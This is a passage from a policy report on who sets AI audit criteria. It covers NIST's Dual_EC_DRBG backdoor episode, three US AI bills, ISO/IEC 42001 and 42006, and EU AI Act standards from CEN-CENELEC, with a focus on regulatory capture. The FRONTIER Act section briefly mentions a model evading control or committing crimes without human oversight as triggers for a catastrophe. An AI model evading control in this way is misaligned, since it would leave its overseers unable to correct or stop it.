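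NIST's guidance gave specific values for P and Q without showing how they were chosen. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly demonstrated that whoever picked the points could have kept such a key, but they did not accuse anyone of doing so. Cryptographers had been uneasy about the method from the beginning, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). The guidance let users generate their own points, but NIST left the suspect ones in place for six years after the demonstration.

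In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which suggested that the NSA had sabotaged Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST quickly responded by strongly advising people to stop using the method and reopening the guidance for public comment until November. It concluded that new points might solve the technical problem but that the public no longer had confidence in the method, and in April 2014 it removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of its revised guidance.

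NIST also asked its main advisory committee to investigate, and the committee brought in a panel of outside experts. NIST staff briefed the panel in May 2014, each expert submitted a report in June, and the committee delivered its recommendations in July, according to a timetable in Kelsey (2015). Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reported the reviewers' finding that NIST had lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and had trusted the NSA too much, which led it to ignore security concerns in 2006. In its own slides from 2014, NIST (2014) acknowledged that, in hindsight, there were many reasons why it "should have rejected or modified" the method.

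By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is stronger evidence of capture than anything in the PCAOB's dispute over quality control. Few people would deny that the public needs secure random numbers. The standard moved away from that interest, and if the reporters read the leaked documents correctly, the NSA intended that. The case is unusual because the influence came from another part of the government. The PCAOB's main protections, such as limits on the number of accountants and on income from audit firms, would not have stopped it.

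The committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST rewrote its rules for developing cryptographic standards, releasing a draft for public comment in 2014 and adopting the final version in 2016. The rules commit NIST to openness, balance and technical merit. These reforms apply to cryptography, but NIST's AI staff face a similar shortage of independent knowledge, since the developers understand their own models best and the NSA has expertise in cyberattacks that it can't fully share.

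Outside experts found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method in full, including both points. They could find weaknesses in an AI test the same way if NIST published the method and the threshold. If the NSA keeps secret its reasons for covering a model, or CAISI raises its concerns only in private, outsiders will have nothing comparable to examine. Publication alone was not enough, however. Researchers correctly and publicly warned of the weakness in 2007, but NIST withdrew its recommendation only after a leak.

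## Bills in Congress that would give the task to a federal regulator

NIST can only advise AI companies, but Congress could give a federal agency binding authority over them. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would require the leading developers to undergo outside examination. A bill can require an audit without specifying the standards, however, and the three differ on what the examiners would measure developers against.

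### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have the director of CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, license private "independent verification organizations" and would require large developers to hire one. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party.

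The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, and the clause creating the post sets no fixed term and no ban on ties to developers. Developers would pay a fee to cover the cost of registering them. The fee would not cover writing rules or licensing verifiers, so Congress would presumably have to fund that work.

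The bill creates two checks. The wider one applies to developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out its plan for testing and safeguards, and must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed that plan.

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which must cover topics listed in the bill. One topic is how the company identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer". The company would therefore choose its own thresholds unless the Under Secretary sets a minimum, which the bill seems to allow but does not require.

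The developer pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules stop the developer from paying extra for a pass, but the auditor still depends on the developer for repeat business.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the regulator sees it.

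A verifier's criteria come from three sources. Congress sets a general standard, the Under Secretary adds minimum requirements for assessments, and each verifier proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applies for a licence. The Under Secretary, advised by expert panels, must find every part of the verifier's plan adequate before granting the licence.

Verifiers must also show that they are independent of the AI industry and report where their money comes from. A verifier loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. It also loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer failed to act.

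The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes at the companies they assess, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Fathom, an organisation that advocates private verification, welcomed the bill as a step towards a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Because the bill would allow so few lawsuits against verifiers, that accountability would depend mainly on the regulator's willingness to revoke licences.

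### How safe is safe enough

The general standard in the July text is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophe is a single incident in which the model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

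If a company committed in its framework to blocking 95% of dangerous requests, an auditor checking compliance with that framework would pass a safeguard that blocks 970 of 1,000. A licensed verifier would also have to estimate how likely the other 30 are to lead to a catastrophe, and whether the model's benefits outweigh that risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model will bring $20 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If one verifier puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, the expected cost is $10 billion a year and the model passes. If another puts it at 3%, the expected cost is $30 billion and the model fails. Sending the safeguard another 1,000 requests would not show which verifier is right. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits a year would pass even with a 9% yearly chance of catastrophe.

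The bill doesn't prescribe this calculation, and the regulator could require a more cautious one. But as written, the standard fits poorly with ISAE 3000, which expects different auditors to reach reasonably consistent results with the same criteria. Either the Under Secretary's rules or the verifiers' own plans would have to make the standard more precise. If this were left to the plans, a developer could look for the licensed verifier with the easiest benchmarks.

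The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, sees its openness as a strength because detailed technical standards in a law would go out of date as AI capabilities and best practices change. This is a good reason for Congress not to write "99%" into a statute, but a weaker reason for the regulator not to set such a number, since the regulator could change it without a new act of Congress.

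### The three proposals of December

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The revised bill keeps the private verifiers. Hashim and colleagues report that it contains no binding federal safety standards and call it the least prescriptive of the three December proposals.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would also use private verifiers, but developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said that only legislation could require every company to accept them.

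The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and CAISI could also require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. This is the only proposal in which the government would clearly both write the criteria and do the testing.

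| Proposal | What the developer must satisfy | Who examines it | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Its own framework; for the largest developers, also the test of benefits against risk | An auditor it hires; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | Blocks new state rules on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | Stay in force |
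| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which must approve the model before release | Private verifiers | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators | Stay in force |

### The case for an agency as author

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors start from the principle that "no industry gets to police itself", as Congresswoman Sara Jacobs put it in a statement (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups likewise asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory and to empower "the government, not AI companies," to set binding standards.

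The best reason to give a federal regulator this task is that the public, which bears the risk, can hold the regulator to account for the threshold it sets, because voters can remove the politicians who supervise it. The July text also requires the regulator to follow the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure by publishing a proposal and considering public comments before adopting it. Companies do not have to do this for their internal standards under the White House accord.

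An agency can also demand information that a voluntary body has to ask for. Under the July text, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The regulator can order an extra assessment at any time, and a violation can cost a developer up to $1 million a day. After a few years, the regulator would know about failures at every frontier developer, while each company's engineers know mainly about failures at their own company. That should help the regulator write better criteria.

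Another advantage is that a common rule would keep a cautious developer from losing customers to a laxer rival. Sponsors of the July text promised companies "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The bill would give companies uniform duties to publish frameworks and accept audits, but it would not guarantee uniform thresholds, so much of this advantage could disappear.

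### Deadlines and delays

The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules, covering the frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. NIST took three times as long to develop its voluntary framework, and the Under Secretary would also have to hire staff, so the regulator would probably miss the deadline.

Missing the deadline for the rules would affect the two checks differently. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the rules would be due on June 30. Large developers would need a published framework and an auditor by January 1, 2028, even if the rules were not ready. In that case, the auditor would apply whatever the company had written.

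The stricter check has no fixed start date. The largest developers must hire a verifier within a year of the regulator licensing the first one that can take on the work. If the regulator licensed that verifier in October 2027, developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029. If the regulator licensed nobody, the check would never start.

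The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills but call this its biggest problem.

The July text requires the regulator to review the framework rules at least once a year. That is a reasonable pace for a public body, though AIUC revises its standard four times as often. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the regulator may raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed a company to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the regulator could not bring it under the law. The restriction does prevent the regulator from gradually extending the law to small companies, which matters to sponsors who promised to leave start-ups alone.

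### Where the expertise would come from

A regulator that doesn't understand the models may end up copying the developers' opinions into its rules. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks licensed verifiers solve this, because they bring specialist knowledge, more capacity than the government and a competitive incentive to do good work.

The competitive incentive is doubtful when verifiers have so few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, counts roughly five frontier labs. A verifier with two of them as clients could lose half its income by giving one a failing assessment. The institute suggests that, with so few labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. It also warns that a requirement to pass a government check is only as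 strong as the agency's capacity to perform the check.

This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress funds it. Five companies need far fewer evaluators than the thousands of companies whose auditors the PCAOB oversees. But each evaluator would have to follow some of the most complex research in the world, and working in a developer's office every day would increase the risk of cultural capture.

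### What the developers want from Congress

Developers can influence a federal standard while Congress drafts the bill, while the agency writes the rules, and while it decides which verifiers to license. They have already begun with the Great American AI Act. After the bill came out in June, critics in the industry objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

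OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This could mean that the company wants rules its rivals can't ignore. It has asked for strict rules before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models when governments first took up the subject. But the July text of the bill also lets a developer write the framework it will be audited against and stops states from adding new requirements. A company that expected regulation anyway might well prefer this kind. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence of whether the bill is strict or lax. Its position on a bill with thresholds set by the government would be more informative.

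Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Companies are entitled to propose laws, and Congress has not adopted this one, so the proposal does not amount to capture. But it shows that developers would still have a role in the drafting if it moved to Washington.

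### A change of administration

Federal policy on AI has already reversed once. CSIS describes the government's shift from safety summits and talk of licensing to opposing states that tried to regulate frontier models. A binding rule would be harder to reverse than NIST's guidance. The regulator would have to propose the repeal and take comments on it, while the White House can order NIST to edit its guidance.

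But an administration that disliked the FRONTIER Act could weaken it without repealing it, because the Commerce Secretary could appoint an Under Secretary who approved lenient verifiers, or none. The July text offers some protection, since state attorneys general who opt in could sue developers for violations even if the federal government did not. However, they could enforce only the federal requirements, even if those had become weak, because the bill would stop their states from writing stronger ones. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, so a state could keep its own criteria if the federal government abandoned the federal ones.

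## ISO/IEC: international committees in which each country has one vote

A federal regulator's criteria would bind developers only where American law applies, but the same companies sell the same models in most of the world. An international standard could give every country the same text to audit against. The main bodies that write such standards are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental organisations in Geneva. They share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has met since April 2018.

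SC 42 has written two standards of particular interest to auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can use these requirements as criteria, and a company that meets them can get a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies how certification firms must carry out those audits and what their staff must know, so it is partly an assurance standard and partly a basis for accreditation.

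### How SC 42 makes a standard

Only countries vote in SC 42, each through one national body, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A company that wants influence sends employees to the committee that decides its country's position. The national body can also name them as experts to SC 42's working groups, which write the drafts. ISO and IEC don't pay the experts, so their employers usually do. In an earlier edition of their rules, ISO/IEC counted the total cost of a standard as including the experts' time, travel, and the Geneva offices that national bodies fund through their dues.

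Since October 5, 2026, ISO and IEC have followed a single rulebook, which sets out seven stages for developing a standard (ISO/IEC, 2026). The table also includes the time limits ISO announced in a letter to its members (ISO, 2026) and the voting threshold from one of its 2026 bulletins.

| Stage | What happens | Limit or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | A group explores an idea that is not yet a project | 24 months |
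| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project | A 12-week ballot, which can drop to 8 weeks |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | Part of the overall limit |
| Committee | National bodies comment until they reach consensus | Part of the overall limit |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft standard | 75% of those voting must approve |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final draft | 75% again |
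| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the text | |

ISO cancels a project that does not reach approval within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months. An idea that used all its time at the preliminary stage and then the full extension could still take six years.

If 40 countries vote on a draft, it needs 30 votes in favour, so 11 countries can block it. Most other committee decisions need only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. ISO defines consensus as no important group still firmly opposing the text, which is a weaker requirement than unanimity.

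### Forty months and twenty-nine months

The start and draft dates below come from the pages *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* and *ISO/IEC 42006* on the AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks standards. The publication date of 42006 comes from ISO/IEC (2025).

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|
| Work started | August 26, 2020 | January 27, 2023 |
| Draft | November 9, 2022 | October 25, 2023 |
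| Published | December 18, 2023 | July 7, 2025 |
| Total time | Nearly 40 months | Just over 29 months |
| AI at the start | GPT-3 could write fluent text, but few people had access to it | ChatGPT, two months old, could answer questions and write short programs |
| AI at the end | GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam and interpret images | Agents could browse websites and carry out coding tasks with many steps |

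The experts wrote most of ISO/IEC 42001 before the current AI market existed. Their draft came out three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and British readers could comment on it until about a month after the release, on January 2, 2023. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which is based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, dates the mass commercialisation of advanced AI to those months.

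The text has still aged fairly well because the drafters included little about the technology and left out what dates fastest, such as specific tests and thresholds. A requirement to assess an AI system's risks, for example, applies equally to a chatbot and a program that sorts job applications.

Both standards were published about four months late. The final vote on 42001 ran from October 6 to December 1, 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). It opened more than 37 months after work started, so the project would have needed an extension under the new 36-month limit.

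Work on 42006 went faster overall. The experts had a draft after nine months. Comments, revisions and votes took another 20 months, including almost nine between October 2024, when ISO/IEC recorded the decision to prepare a final draft, and publication.

For more than 18 months, then, companies could get 42001 certificates while the AI-specific rules for certifiers were unfinished. Certifiers could follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. But BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the new standard includes competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. The auditor who issued an early certificate may therefore have known less about AI than one who issued a recent certificate.

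### What a 42001 certificate shows

To earn a certificate, a company must write an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. It must also keep records, so a policy that nobody followed should fail a competent audit. A customer who knows nothing about a supplier learns from the certificate that someone there is in charge of AI risk and that an outsider has checked.

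A customer does not learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate how much risk the supplier accepts. The standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires a company to have criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but the company sets those criteria. If a risk exceeds them, the company must plan how to treat it, and its own managers approve both the plan and whatever risk remains. NIST's framework also leaves the threshold to the company, but under 42001 an independent firm then issues a certificate, which a hurried buyer could easily mistake for a judgment on safety.

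The company also decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a developer could apparently certify the division that sells office software and leave out the team that trains its next model. It can exclude controls on the standard's reference list if it justifies each exclusion in a "statement of applicability". Anyone relying on a certificate should ask to see the stated scope and this statement, though the standard requires companies to share their list of necessary controls only "as appropriate".

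ISO (2023) acknowledges these limits, describing 42001 as a standard for managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". There is also a good argument for certifying the organisation, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models. Some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that a certificate for a language model could soon lose its value because developers keep changing the model.

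The law generally doesn't require companies to follow 42001, and Roberts and Ziosi found that few companies adopt international AI standards. They name Anthropic and the IT company Infosys among the early users of 42001, but call such cases exceptions. In some industries, a few dominant customers can force suppliers to get certified, but companies in almost every industry buy AI models, so no small group of customers has that power.

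Governments can provide the pressure instead. A World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. Europe adopted 42001 as a European standard in 2026 (listing from Slovenia's standards institute, SIST, 2026). But the EU commissioned separate standards for its AI Act because it judged several international ones inadequate for that purpose. Accountants are also entering the market for certificates. In July 2026, the accounting firm Aprio won accreditation to certify companies (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*).

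### Who takes part

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating countries and 16 observers. By September 2025 there were 49 participants, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*. About a third of the member countries are developing countries. About 250 people attend each full meeting, half of them online.

Some countries have far more influence than others over how the committee runs. Of the 19 leadership and secretarial posts in the plan, the United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan holds three, and China and South Africa hold one each. ANSI provides the secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, has chaired the committee since it began. ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. The new rules encourage the country that runs a committee to consider chairs from other countries.

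Several large technology companies sit on the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the committee's participants, which in April 2024 included Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with San Jose State University and several parts of the federal government, among them the NSA. The NSA has relevant security expertise, but it also had a part in NIST's flawed random-number standard, so other countries have reason to read American security proposals carefully.

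Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the committees. A company's chatbot works without sharing a standard with a rival's, unlike trains, which need a common gauge to use another company's tracks. These developers have therefore put more effort into faster bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Their absence makes it harder for them to weaken a standard, but it also leaves the committees without the people who know the most capable models best.

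Civil society's share of the 800 experts is hard to establish, because standards organisations publish very little about who proposes and drafts their texts. The list of outside organisations with an official link to SC 42, which lets them follow its work without a vote, gives a rough indication. Of the 29 that ISO names, only three mainly represent consumers, workers or civil-society groups: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Such a link can be useful, as when the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation on the list, proposed a project that SC 42 has since taken on.

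The largest burden of taking part is probably time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies pay experts generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Five hours a week over the 40 months that 42001 took is about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. By that estimate, someone who joined on the day that work on 42006 started would not have been comfortable until at least nine months after the draft came out.

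Travel and copies of the standards are smaller costs. Recent full meetings took place in Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi, although attending remotely saves the fare. ISO 42001 costs 225 Swiss francs for 51 pages, and ISO (2025) charges another 159 francs for the 31 pages of 42006. Members of the British public could read the draft of 42001 with a free account while it was open for comment, but they have to buy the final version to check a company's certificate against it.

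### Whether equal votes prevent capture

Defenders of ISO and IEC can point to protections that the American arrangements lack. Six companies hold all the board seats at the Frontier Model Forum, while a company with experts on a single national committee in SC 42 can influence one vote out of 49. The White House could tell NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework, but removing a clause from ISO/IEC 42001 would require the agreement of three-quarters of the countries that voted, and the American vote would count the same as Ireland's. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees generally respected the process, and one called AI the most diverse standards work they had seen.

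Some countries have more influence than others, even though each has one vote. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, explains that experts settle most of the technical choices before countries vote, and that these choices are then hard to reverse. Countries therefore have more influence if they hear about a proposal early and arrive with an agreed position. Büthe and Mattli argue that their ability to do this depends on how well their own standards system fits the international one. In most European countries, one national body passes information to companies and takes a single position back to ISO or IEC. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which ANSI coordinates only loosely.

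Büthe and Mattli's surveys of companies supported this explanation. European companies tended to do better than American ones in ISO and IEC, despite the size of the American economy. American companies had the advantage in international accounting standards, because FASB gave them a single strong channel. The American handicap is probably smaller in AI, where one committee forms the national position and Americans hold the chair and secretariat of SC 42. NIST's zero drafts, which aim to give SC 42 a well-developed text at the start, could give the United States the same benefit of arriving early and prepared.

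Büthe and Mattli's theory mainly concerns competition between countries, but a multinational company can work through several countries at once. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies place experts on several national committees, which lets them influence more than one vote. If 40 countries vote on a draft, a company would have to persuade 11 national committees to block it, which is difficult but conceivable for a company with offices in dozens of countries. To get its own draft adopted, it would have to persuade 30. The voting rules therefore protect the public better against a company trying to pass a weak standard than against one trying to block a strict standard.

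Low turnout makes it easier to block a draft. The 75% threshold applies only to countries that cast a vote, so if 20 do, six can defeat the draft. Delegations from richer countries are larger and more active, and interviewees said that countries in the Global South often abstain.

These interviews show that companies have an opportunity to capture the process. They don't link a particular change in a standard to a particular company, which Carpenter and Moss's test would require, and outsiders would struggle to do so because so few records of the drafting are public. This secrecy also matters to auditors, because ISAE 3000's presumption in favour of criteria written by experts applies only if the experts followed a transparent procedure. ISO and IEC probably meet that condition by publishing their rules and inviting comments on drafts, but a reader of 42001 still can't find out who argued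 for leaving something out.

### What to standardise, when and by whom

Roberts and Ziosi argue that ISO and IEC should standardise "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and leave "leading-edge" ones, where methods are still changing, to faster bodies. ISO and IEC would write general rules for procedures and management, and the faster bodies would write detailed specifications, such as how to test a new type of model. For the faster bodies, they suggest government AI safety institutes and industry consortia such as MLCommons, which publishes performance and safety tests. For example, an international standard might require a company to evaluate its model in a certain order, and MLCommons would supply the test.

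This conclusion is based on a case study of bias in language models. Researchers have well-established ways to check for bias in a program that accepts or rejects job applicants, because they can compare acceptance rates across groups. A language model produces text for thousands of purposes, so there is no single rate to compare. Committees that work by consensus can't easily write a standard while experts disagree about what to measure.

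Countries also disagree about what counts as fair. An American rule of thumb treats one group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's. If an employer accepts 50% of male applicants, for example, it should accept at least 40% of female applicants. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. ISO and IEC have avoided some of these disputes by treating bias as a problem of accuracy, which leaves out the question of what is fair.

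One alternative Roberts and Ziosi consider is to let newer organisations replace ISO and IEC, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards succeeded and ISO's largely failed. But companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together. A safety standard mainly protects other people, so companies have less reason to write or adopt a strict one without outside pressure. ISO and IEC can supply some of that pressure because governments and certification firms already use their standards.

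The other alternative is to speed up ISO and IEC. Committees have usually taken 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, and special routes have let outside organisations submit finished texts for quicker approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these routes were still slow compared with AI development and that lighter scrutiny increases the risk of corporate capture. The 2026 rules replace them with a new adoption process, which will need the same scrutiny. Wider participation gives the standards much of their legitimacy, but it has also slowed the work. Some interviewees complained that new members reopened points on which the others had nearly agreed.

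Their proposed division of labour would suit a text that takes three years to write, but it leaves the most important decision in an audit to another body. ISO and IEC would require the company to test the safeguard that blocks 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests, while the other body would choose the requests and perhaps the pass mark. If that body were an industry consortium, developers could regain the influence that national voting denies them. Government institutes would be a safer choice, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with international committees appeared weak.

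The case study may also make international agreement look harder than it is, because it concerns fairness, on which countries' laws and values differ widely. Few governments would dispute that a model should not help someone build a biological weapon, so agreement on severe risks might be easier, at least once experts knew how to measure them. Parts of an audit are also less novel than the models. Statisticians have long known how to calculate how large a sample an auditor needs to distinguish a 97% blocking rate from a 99% one, and an international committee could standardise that calculation now.

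SC 42's 2025 business plan includes a series of standards on testing AI systems, with an introduction due within about three years. The committee expects a document on testing systems that continue to learn after release to take five years or more. One of its working groups also lists a "potential AGI related topic", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The group has put that in 2030 at the earliest.

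## CEN-CENELEC: European standards that carry legal effect

A company can ignore an ISO/IEC standard unless a law or a customer requires it. The European Union, however, gives legal effect to some standards that private bodies write. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, but often states them in general terms. For example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not say how much risk is acceptable.

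The EU leaves such details to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, many of which also vote in ISO and IEC. CENELEC covers electrical technology and CEN covers most other fields. Their work for the Act concerns high-risk systems, while the general-purpose models behind chatbots fall under a separate code of practice.

### From a request to a legal presumption

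The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests standards on particular requirements of the Act. CEN and CENELEC then draft them through JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts, who write the texts in five working groups, but only national delegations vote. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body, and then normally to a formal vote.

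In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it checks whether the finished standard fulfils the request and protects people as the Act intends. If so, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

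Harmonised standards are standards written at the Commission's request to give detail to an EU law. Once the Official Journal has cited one, Article 40 of the Act gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law treats their systems as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. If a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and follows a cited standard on data quality, a regulator who thinks the program's data were poor would have to prove it. A competitor that ignored the standard could still sell its program but would have to show in some other way that its data met the Act, so most companies will probably prefer to follow the standard.

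The drafters' choices matter more because most companies will assess their own high-risk systems. For certain biometric systems, the Act lets a company skip an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If no such standards exist, the company must bring in an outside assessor.

The Commission can refuse a standard but can't rewrite its technical content, much as the SEC can reject a PCAOB rule. For some earlier standards, outside consultants assessed the drafts for the Commission, including the accounting firm EY, which also has people on JTC 21. For the AI standards the Commission is using its own staff, who it says have the necessary expertise. They use a checklist to assess, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. Auditors judge criteria in a similar way under ISAE 3000. In February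 2025, about a dozen officials tried out the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption as the standards. It may do this if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss its deadline, depart from its terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable time. A company that doesn't follow the specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

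The Commission could use this power to put pressure on slow drafters, but it has been reluctant to do so. In February 2026, with the standards long overdue, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Such guidance would explain how the Commission reads the Act but would not give companies the presumption of conformity. The Commission said it valued standards as a reflection of consensus between industry and other groups, and would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards inadequate.

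### Late standards and a postponed law

The dates in the table come from EU documents and, for the quality management standard, from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, and Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards on ten aspects of AI |
| August 1, 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
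| October 2024 | The project for a quality management standard wins approval |
| April 2025 | The original deadline for the standards passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a faster procedure; the enquiry on the quality management draft opens |
| July 12, 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality management standard, EN 18286 |
| July 27, 2026 | A new law postponing the high-risk requirements enters into force |
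| October 14, 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements begin for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The standard took 21 months from project approval to adoption, about half as long as ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how a company governs and documents its AI work and controls a system throughout its life. The law firm CMS noted that the draft defined quality as complying with regulation and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ordinary quality standards aim at customer satisfaction. But EN 18286 is still a management-system standard, so an auditor can't use it to determine how much bias in a hiring program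 is too much.

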